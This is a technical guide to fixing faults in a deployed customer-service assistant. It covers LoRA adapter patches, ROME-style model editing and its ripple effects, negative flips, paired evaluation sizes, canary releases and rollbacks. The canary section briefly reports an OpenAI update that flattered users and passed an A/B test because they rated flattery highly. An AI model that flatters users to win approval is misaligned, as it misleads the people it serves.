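Patches that work separately can still interfere with each other. Suppose one patch raises the logit of "five" by 2 when a message mentions refunds, and another raises the logit of "three" by 3 when a message mentions delivery. A customer who asks when the refund for a late delivery will arrive triggers both, and "three" gains on "five". Airbnb has three rules to limit such problems:

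- Engineers merge patches that respond to overlapping inputs, and train the combination instead of just adding the patches together.
- When the patches for one category approach the number of corrections an adapter can absorb, engineers fold them into a full retraining.
- The system unloads any patch that no request has triggered for a set period, because engineers have to validate every loaded patch again whenever something it depends on changes.

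Saberidokht doesn't report how many patches succeeded or how often they made other answers worse. The procedure is sensible, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works.

### How many facts an adapter can absorb

Airbnb bases its limit on *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* by Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), who put 21,036 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B, each with ten different prompts. They classed a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was wrong every time. They then trained rank-1 adapters on up to 3,000 unknown facts, repeated all the questions, and also ran MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

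| New facts in training | Share learned | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 66.0% |
| 100 | 98% | 66.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 57.9% |

The adapters learned almost all the facts they were trained on, but the model got worse at answering other questions. After training on ten facts, it never gave the right answer to 409 of the 2,732 questions it had previously always got right. It also overused a few answers, and gave the name of the French town Alençon 9,393 times.

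The model also stopped declining to answer. Before training, it declined 3,189 questions, or 15% of the total. After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. Every training example contained an answer, which probably taught the model to answer every question. If a shop trains an adapter on refund questions, its assistant could therefore start inventing answers about couriers it has no information on. Training it to decline some questions as well might prevent this, but the experiment didn't test that.

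Saberidokht interprets the study as showing that adapters reliably absorb corrections up to a few hundred examples. This holds for the new facts, but the damage to other abilities began at ten examples.

The Llama adapters probably had enough space to store all 3,000 facts. They had about 1.8 million weights, and the rank-1 adapters that Tan and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5 models stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per trainable weight. At 2 bits per weight, the Llama adapters would have more than 1,000 bits for each fact, and a four-token answer needs about 70 at most. A more likely explanation than lack of space is that the adapters changed activations that many other answers also depend on.

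Pletenev and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by adding known facts or paraphrases of the new questions. Adding one known fact for each new one raised the MMLU score from 57.9% to 62.3% with 3,000 new facts, but adding ten for each lowered it from 64.9% to 55.4% with 500. Paraphrases improved results on a test of truthfulness, but with 3,000 new facts and ten paraphrases of each, the MMLU score fell to 44.1%.

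Gentler training might do less damage. The researchers went through the data ten times at a high learning rate and didn't test whether stopping earlier would reduce the harm. Training on ten facts did more harm than training on 100, which suggests that the small, repetitive training set was part of the problem. Most of the results also come from one model. Still, adapters of rank 1 did this damage, so keeping the rank below 50 doesn't make a patch safe, and Airbnb's gates matter more than its limit on rank.

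### Model editing and the layer as a memory

Model editing assumes that engineers can find where a model stores a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the first run's activations at one position in one layer.

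Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layers' MLPs, the parts that process each position separately.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory. Its input $k$, the key, represents the subject, and its output $v = Wk$, the value, contains what the model has stored about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes a fact in three steps:

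1. It computes the subject's key $k_*$ by averaging the MLP's activations at the last token of the name over 50 texts with random beginnings.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the new answer probable but hardly changes what the model predicts after the subject's name and "is a".
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

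The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. It steers the update away from the directions of common keys. The update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, except that engineers calculate it instead of training it.

A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be identity matrices, so that every key initially produces itself. The key (1, 0) stands for the shop, and the edit should give it the value (0, 1). Then $\Lambda$ is (0, 1) − (1, 0), or (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

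$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the shop | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated courier | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), the shop's outlet store | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The courier's key doesn't overlap with the shop's, so its output stays the same. The outlet's key overlaps by 0.8, so its output moves by 0.8 times $\Lambda$. This change would be desirable if (0.8, 0.6) were the key for another way of writing the shop's name, but it is an error if the outlet has its own refund policy. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the overlap.

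ROME did fairly well at changing a chosen fact without changing similar facts about other subjects. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, starting from the original model for each edit. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, two rival methods also made the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine, but ROME didn't.

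### Ripple effects on related facts

Changing one fact can change others. If the shop's refund period falls from ten working days to five, the answer to "Will I have the money by next Monday?" may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. They built a benchmark to test whether models answer such questions consistently after an edit, and found that models edited with prominent methods often don't.

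A model can store a statement separately from its reversed form, so changing both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues note that this happens with "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, much like the overlap in the toy case, where the outlet's output changed because its key resembled the shop's. A question about next Monday depends logically on the refund period, but its key may barely overlap with the shop's, and then the edit won't change the answer.

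### Edited models judged by their whole answers

Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, but this does not test the whole replies that customers see. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary factual questions and edited each model on the ones it had answered wrongly. By the field's usual tests, editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When an edited Llama 2 model wrote its own answers, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1% and ROME 58.5%, while GRACE, which keeps its corrections in an added module, reached 1.2%.

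Harder questions explain little of the gap, because success also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on an older set of questions. Yang and colleagues traced it to the way researchers had been testing:

- The test question had the same wording as the edit, with no instructions around it.
- The test supplied the right earlier tokens at every step, a technique called teacher forcing.
- It cut the answer off at the length of the right one.
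- It gave partial credit for each matching token.

Suppose the right answer is "five working days" but the edited model would write "ten working days". With teacher forcing, the test replaces "ten" with "five" before the model predicts the next token, so the answer scores two out of three. If the model would write "five working days, or ten for most customers", the test cuts the answer off after "days", so the error isn't counted.

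On Llama 3, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the test let the model finish its answers instead of cutting them off. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. An operator could trim some of these replies, so a few of the failures are less serious than they appear from the figures, but trimming wouldn't help where the model contradicts itself.

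### Many edits in a row

Many facts about a shop change over the years, and the edits that update them interfere with one another. In the toy case, an engineer might notice that the first edit spoiled the outlet's output and make a second edit to restore it to (0.8, 0.6). The second edit also moves the shop's output from (0, 1) to (0.64, 0.36), which undoes part of the original correction.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. Average success across editing methods fell to 9.3%, or about 3% without FT-M, according to their detailed results. Their text instead gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M. FT-M kept 40.5% of its edits but destroyed most other knowledge, scoring between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions, depending on the model. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded.

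MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once, did best when it made all 1,000 edits together, but even then its success rate stayed below 30%. Engineers who edit a model repeatedly would therefore do better to keep a list of all the edits and apply them together to the original weights than to edit an already edited model. The tested models had seven or eight billion weights and date from 2023 and 2024, so larger, newer models may behave differently.

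### AlphaEdit and the use of editing in practice

*AlphaEdit* (2024) is designed to prevent this decline by restricting each update to the null space of the keys for the knowledge it should preserve. Directions in this space are orthogonal to those keys, so the update can't change the outputs for those keys.

In the toy case, an engineer could protect the outlet's key (0.8, 0.6) by restricting the update to the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8). The shop's key still produces (0, 1), and the outlet's output no longer changes. But the courier's output, which the original edit left alone, moves from (0, 1) to about (1.33, −0.33). Protecting both the outlet and the courier would leave no direction in which to edit. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more directions for editing, but the method guarantees unchanged outputs only for the keys that engineers chose to protect.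 The method also doesn't make the model update facts that follow from the edited one.

Yang and colleagues cite AlphaEdit but didn't test it, so their figures don't show how well it works when models write whole answers. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) re-examines the method, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) re-examines how edits affect related facts.

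None of these papers includes an example of a laboratory correcting its production models by editing them. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not a practical method for large-scale training. Airbnb cites their work in support of small, targeted changes, but trains adapters instead. OpenAI's published remedies for the goblins didn't include editing. Companies may use editing without announcing it, but operators have no public record of it succeeding in production.

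### Choosing between the methods

| | Retraining | Adapter | Model editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for a full retraining | Under an hour for Airbnb's micro adapters, days for large ones | A short calculation for each fact |
| Reach to other wordings | Good if the training examples are varied | Depends on the examples | 96% for ROME by comparing probabilities, but 41% to 57% when models wrote whole answers |
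| Side effects | Can reach any ability | Can be broad even with ten new facts | Small after one edit, severe after 1,000 |
| Reversibility | Restoring the old weights also removes every other improvement | Engineers can unload a separate adapter | Engineers can restore a saved copy, or subtract the update |

Subtracting an edit from the weights is safe only if no other edit has followed it. ROME calculates each update from the current weights, so removing an early edit leaves later ones that were calculated for different weights.

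Correcting the policy page is still the best way to fix the refund period, but the working-day error is a good reason to change the weights. Engineers could start by training a small separate adapter on varied examples from countries with different weekends, along with ordinary questions that the assistant already answers well. If the assistant sometimes gets the date right, they could train the adapter with rewards instead, since a program can check the date. They can unload the adapter if tests show that it has made other answers worse.

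## Checking a correction and releasing it in stages

Suppose the shop's engineers have trained an adapter to count working days correctly where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. They still don't know whether it works beyond its training examples or what else it has changed. They find out in five steps:

1. Confirm that the reported failure is gone, including with other wordings.
2. Check that answers that used to be right still are.
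3. Give the new version to a small share of customers.
4. Widen that share in stages, and keep a way back.
5. Add the case to the tests that run before every later release.

The same steps apply to a new prompt, policy page or search program.

### Confirming that the failure is gone

The engineers first run their new tests on the old version, because a test that the old version passes can't show that the correction worked. Counting five working days with a Saturday–Sunday weekend gives a different date from counting with a Friday–Saturday weekend only when the item is returned on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday. For a return on Friday 9 October 2026, counting from Monday to Friday gives 16 October, but the right answer with a Friday–Saturday weekend is Thursday 15 October. For a return on Monday 5 October, both counts give Monday 12 October, because five working days and a two-day weekend make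 exactly a week. A test set containing only returns from Monday to Thursday would therefore miss the fault.

One correct reply is weak evidence that a correction worked, so the engineers repeat each test. If the old version failed on 30% of runs, nine correct replies in a row would occur only 4% of the time if the correction had made no difference. If it failed on just 5% of runs, the engineers would need 63 correct replies in a row for equally strong evidence.

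The engineers then change the wording, language, date and country. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest testing close variations of a request, other questions that users might plausibly ask, and stress scenarios. These variants have to stay out of the adapter's training data, or they only test whether it has memorised the answers. The engineers also need the same questions from customers with a Saturday–Sunday weekend, because an adapter that treated Sunday to Thursday as the working week for everybody would pass all the other tests.

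### Negative flips and unchanged averages

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

Both versions are right 90% of the time, but the new one gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right. If all 40 are about gift cards, the shop has a serious new fault that the average doesn't show.

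In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues measured negative flips in language models of the time. They trained BERT, a Google model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, then repeated the training with a different random seed. Average accuracy was 86.03% both times, yet 4.17% of the roughly 400 test pairs, or about 17, went from right to wrong. On another task, replacing BERT with a larger version raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.82% of inputs.

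Xie and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs, which gives 4.0% in the table above. Some later papers divide by the number of inputs that the old version got right, which gives 4.4%. The two rates differ much more when the old version was often wrong.

More recent models also get worse on some questions when developers update them, though the evidence comes from small open models. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Accuracy rose by more than the estimated noise on 11.0% of the questions and fell by more than that on 10.3%. Llama 3.1 did better in economics, law and psychology and worse in physics. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose on 15.3% of questions and fell on 12.7%, but chance could have produced that many declines.

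Researchers usually count negative flips from one run of each version at temperature zero. For Llama, this method missed 42% of the changes that Cacioli classed as reliable, and a quarter of the changes it found weren't reliable. Engineers can rerun the questions that appear to have flipped, but they would also have to rerun some of the others to find the changes a single run misses.

A new search program can cause negative flips even if the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a long-established keyword search, with three newer programs. On 648 financial questions with ten passages each, one of them, BGE, found a relevant passage for 462 questions, compared with 306 for BM25. But BGE failed on 28 of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. On a larger set of general questions, combining the BGE and BM25 rankings reduced such losses from 97 to 23,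 but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. An operator therefore has to decide how many new successes to give up to protect old ones.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Xie and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's probabilities on examples that the new model had begun to get wrong. Across seven tasks, this lowered the average negative flip rate from 4.57% to 2.91% when they moved to the larger BERT. Such methods can make new learning harder. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting a classifier's old categories may cause it to learn new ones poorly.

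An operator could send risky requests back to the old model instead of retraining the new one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would identify these requests. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions. For code, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often. When the researchers sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Sending requests back can also introduce errors, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right.

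A correction that makes an assistant decline more often can also make it withhold correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore measures how many previously correct answers a system now withholds, and uses data kept out of training to set the threshold for declining.

### How many test inputs a comparison needs

Suppose the engineers want to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If each version answers a separate random sample, the formula used for live monitoring gives

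$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.87 \times 0.13)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770$$

graded answers per version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If $l$ is the share of questions that the new version loses and $g$ the share that it gains, the number needed is

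$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[l+g-(l-g)^2\right]}{(l-g)^2}$$

If the new version loses 4% and gains 1%, detecting the net fall of three points takes about 430 questions, of which the engineers would expect about 17 to be losses and four to be gains. The saving depends on how many answers change. If the new version loses 8% and gains 5%, the net fall is still three points, but detecting it takes about 1,125 questions.

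In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that paired tests reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against adapting an ordinary sample-size calculator to paired data. In one example, a common shortcut gave 515 questions with three of five tools, when the correct number was 1,028.

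These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten wordings of one refund question contain less information than ten different questions, because the assistant will often get all ten right or all ten wrong. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error about three times as large. Without this adjustment, a team could mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

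Repeating each question also helps the test detect smaller differences between versions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each version answers every question ten times instead of once. Repeats reduce the effect of randomness in the replies on the score, but they can't make up for having too few questions.

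A sample large enough to compare averages may still be too small to rule out rare but costly failures. If none of 430 test conversations ends in a refund to the wrong account, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, or 70 in every 10,000 conversations. Exact checks on each payment protect better against this kind of failure.

### Noise from the evaluation itself

A version's score can change even when its answers don't, because generated references and judges' scores vary between runs, as they did at Airbnb.

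Noise also creates false flips. If a judge gives a wrong verdict at random on 3% of answers, the example with 4% lost and 1% gained would need about 1,000 questions instead of about 430.

Airbnb's cache of references and scores reduces this problem. If both versions give the same reply to a question, both replies get the same stored score, so the judge can't create a false flip. If half the replies are identical in both versions, the number needed falls to about 720.

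The cache also stores the judge's errors. An error on a reply that both versions give affects their scores equally and doesn't change the comparison, but an error on a reply that only one version gives distorts the comparison every time it is run.

Usually, few enough verdicts change that people can read them all. In the example with 430 questions, about 21 would change without judge noise. Judges can also score those answers several times. Saberidokht gives a stable example, with scores between 0.78 and 0.81, and an unstable one, with scores between 0.45 and 0.88. Repeating every judgement would use too much computation, but a team can do it for the answers that decide a release.

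### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. Engineers can compare the two on real traffic without exposing customers to a new fault. Both versions answer the same requests, so engineers can use the smaller sample sizes for paired comparisons.

In a shadow run, the new version must not be able to act. If both versions could issue refunds, a customer might be paid twice. Engineers therefore let the new version use real tools only to read data, and simulate tools that change something, such as the payment system. A shadow run therefore can't fully test actions such as refunds.

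Shadow runs also become less realistic after the first reply, because the customer's next message responds to what the old version said. Engineers can compare each turn separately, but they can't tell how the new version's conversation would have ended. Processing each request twice also costs more and creates another copy of customers' data to protect.

### Canary releases and waiting periods

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of real customers. The software should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that nobody switches mid-conversation. Engineers compare these customers with others who use the old version on the same days. If they compared them with last week's customers instead, they could mistake the effect of a holiday or a delivery strike for an effect of the change.

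The two groups ask different questions, so a canary needs the larger samples required for an unpaired comparison. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a week, starts from a 90% success rate and grades every canary conversation, along with an equal number from the old version. The table shows how long the canary would have to run to have an 80% chance of detecting falls of various sizes in the success rate.

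| Success rate falls to | Graded conversations per version | Time with 1% of traffic | Time with 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 60 | 4 days | less than a day |
| 80% | about 200 | 2 weeks | 1 to 2 days |
| 85% | about 680 | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| 87% | about 1,770 | 18 weeks | 12 days |

A canary release to 1% of users can catch a disastrous change quickly but is nearly useless for finding a small decline. It makes sense to start at 1%, where a disaster affects few people, and then move to 10% or more for long enough to detect smaller faults.

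A random 1% of customers may include hardly anybody with a Friday–Saturday weekend. The engineers would learn more about the working-day adapter from a canary release to customers in countries with that weekend. They could also load the adapter only for those customers, which would protect everyone else from its side effects.

Each stage has to last long enough for failures to appear. A customer who is told the wrong refund date may complain only when the money fails to arrive, a week or more later. Weekend traffic may also differ from weekday traffic. The shop might therefore keep the adapter at 10% for two weeks, even if the first 1,000 conversations look fine. Some faults need more specific conditions, like the Claude Code bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

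The measure used to judge the canary must also be able to detect the fault. OpenAI's sycophantic update did well in an A/B test because users rated flattering responses highly. A larger canary judged by the same ratings would have produced stronger evidence in favour of the update.

### Automatic rollback triggers

A rollback trigger is a condition under which software automatically restores the previous version. It works best for failures that code can detect immediately, such as malformed output, failed tool calls or long delays.

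Suppose 0.5% of the assistant's replies are normally malformed. The engineers would then expect two or three malformed replies among the first 500 from the canary, and they could set the software to roll back at the eighth. If the malformed rate hasn't changed, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.4%. If it has risen to 3%, the software will roll back about 98% of the time, usually before the canary reaches 500 replies. The software can check the count after every reply without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the 0.4% already covers all 500 replies.

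A single severe failure, such as a refund to the wrong account, should stop the release even if every average looks good. Slower signals, such as a judge's scores, are less suitable for automatic rollback because they are noisy and biased, but they can pause the release while a person reads the conversations.

Saberidokht doesn't report which measures trigger Airbnb's automatic rollbacks or how often they have happened. The right thresholds depend on the system, so a team would have to set its own by replaying old logs. Deliberately triggering a rollback before the release also helps, since an untested rollback may fail when it's needed.

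### One version record for the whole system

A rollback has to restore a combination of model and index that worked. Suppose engineers install a new embedding model and use it to recompute the vector for every passage in the search index. If a fault appears and they restore the old model but keep the new index, the search will return nearly random passages, because the two models' vectors aren't comparable. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describes training methods that keep new vectors comparable with old ones, but most of these methods need the old model during training.

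A joint version record keeps mismatched parts from running together. It assigns one number to the combination of model, adapter, prompt, index, embedding model, tools, settings and serving code that passed the tests together. The software logs this number with every request and switches all the parts at once. Current facts, such as the refund period, need to stay outside the record, or a rollback would also restore outdated facts.

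Girme and colleagues advise changing one variable at a time during development. They first hold the model fixed and vary the prompt, then hold the prompt fixed and vary the model, and finally vary the serving configuration. This makes it easier to explain a change in quality, but the final combination still needs its own test because the prompt, model and serving configuration can interact.

Many applications aren't set up to keep joint records. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes on GitHub that replaced models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired or planned to retire. In 94% of the changes examined in detail, developers had to edit source code to change the model's name, and in 26% the name appeared in three or more files. A team that misses one of these files will have two models in the same application.

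A provider's service may change even if the recorded model name stays the same. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed something without announcing it. Ordinary variation between replies could also explain a single failure, so repeated runs on both days would have been more informative.

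### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring the old version changes only what happens next. Customers have already read the wrong replies, and the payment system may already have sent the money. Wrong answers also stay in the conversation history, and the restored version may repeat them. If the shop has used the faulty replies as training examples, a later model can learn the same fault, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

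The version number in the log lets the shop find everyone who received a reply from the faulty version and correct what it told them. Prevention is safer for actions that are hard to reverse. During the canary, the shop could require an employee to approve refunds, or hold each payment for an hour so a trigger has time to stop it.

Sometimes a team can't roll back because the old version no longer exists. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-4, o1 and several other models for 23 October 2026, after which its API customers can't return to them. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes moving applications off now-retired models were made after the shutdown date. Not all of those applications were broken, since some were probably not in use and some retired models may have kept working for a while. But one application gave the same answer whenever a request failed, so it identified every dog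 as a golden retriever. A team that relies on one model for rollback therefore has to track that model's retirement date and test a replacement before then.

### Permanent tests

After the release, the engineers add the original failure and its variants to a regression suite, a set of tests that check old behaviour before every later change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact suite of essential tasks and past failures, to be run whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt or the search ranking, or makes a major update to the documents. The suite checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals and other broken requirements, without requiring identical wording.

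This suite should include format checks even if the original fault was unrelated to format. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which covers industrial equipment, predicts that updates will break the output format more often than they damage reasoning. In the *Test Before You Deploy* trial, for example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

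Few developers seem to run such tests when they replace a retired model. In Kim's sample, only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of testing code. Some teams may test without recording it in public, so the true share could be higher.

Engineers also have to update permanent tests whenever the shop's policies change.

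### Overfitting to the tests

A test becomes less informative each time engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they write 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 90%, and try each on 200 questions. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 94% on average, purely by chance. On new questions that prompt will still succeed 90% of the time, so the test overestimates its success rate by about four points. Prompts tested on the same questions usually share many errors, so this overestimate is often smaller in practice, but it grows as the team tries more versions.

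Engineers can also fit a system to its tests more directly, by reading each failure and adding an instruction for it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. Its engineers update the prompts for failed tasks and rerun the tests until all pass. A perfect score then shows only that the engineers have dealt with those tests. Tursio therefore runs separate regression tests on its existing workload, and adds to the first set of tests if it finds new failures.

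A held-out set is a collection of questions that engineers don't use while they develop a correction. They run it only to decide whether to release. Keeping it useful takes some discipline:

- Different wordings of the same question, and messages from the same conversation, all go into the same set. Otherwise the held-out set contains near copies of questions the engineers have already worked on.
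- If engineers read a held-out failure and change the system to fix it, that question moves to the development set and a new one replaces it.
- New questions come from recent traffic, so the set also covers products and customers that didn't exist when the team wrote its first tests.

A team that keeps submitting versions until one scores high enough on the held-out questions will eventually succeed by chance, even if it never reads the questions. Limiting the number of attempts and confirming the result on fresh questions both reduce this risk.

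The same problem affects judges. Girme and colleagues describe improving judges with samples from the best candidates, using those judges to choose among the next candidates, and repeating the process until both stabilise. This can make the judge more accurate, but a judge and an assistant developed together may miss the same errors. Held-out replies graded by people provide a check that neither has influenced. If the assistant scores 96% on the development set and 89% on the held-out set, 89% is the better estimate of what customers will experience.
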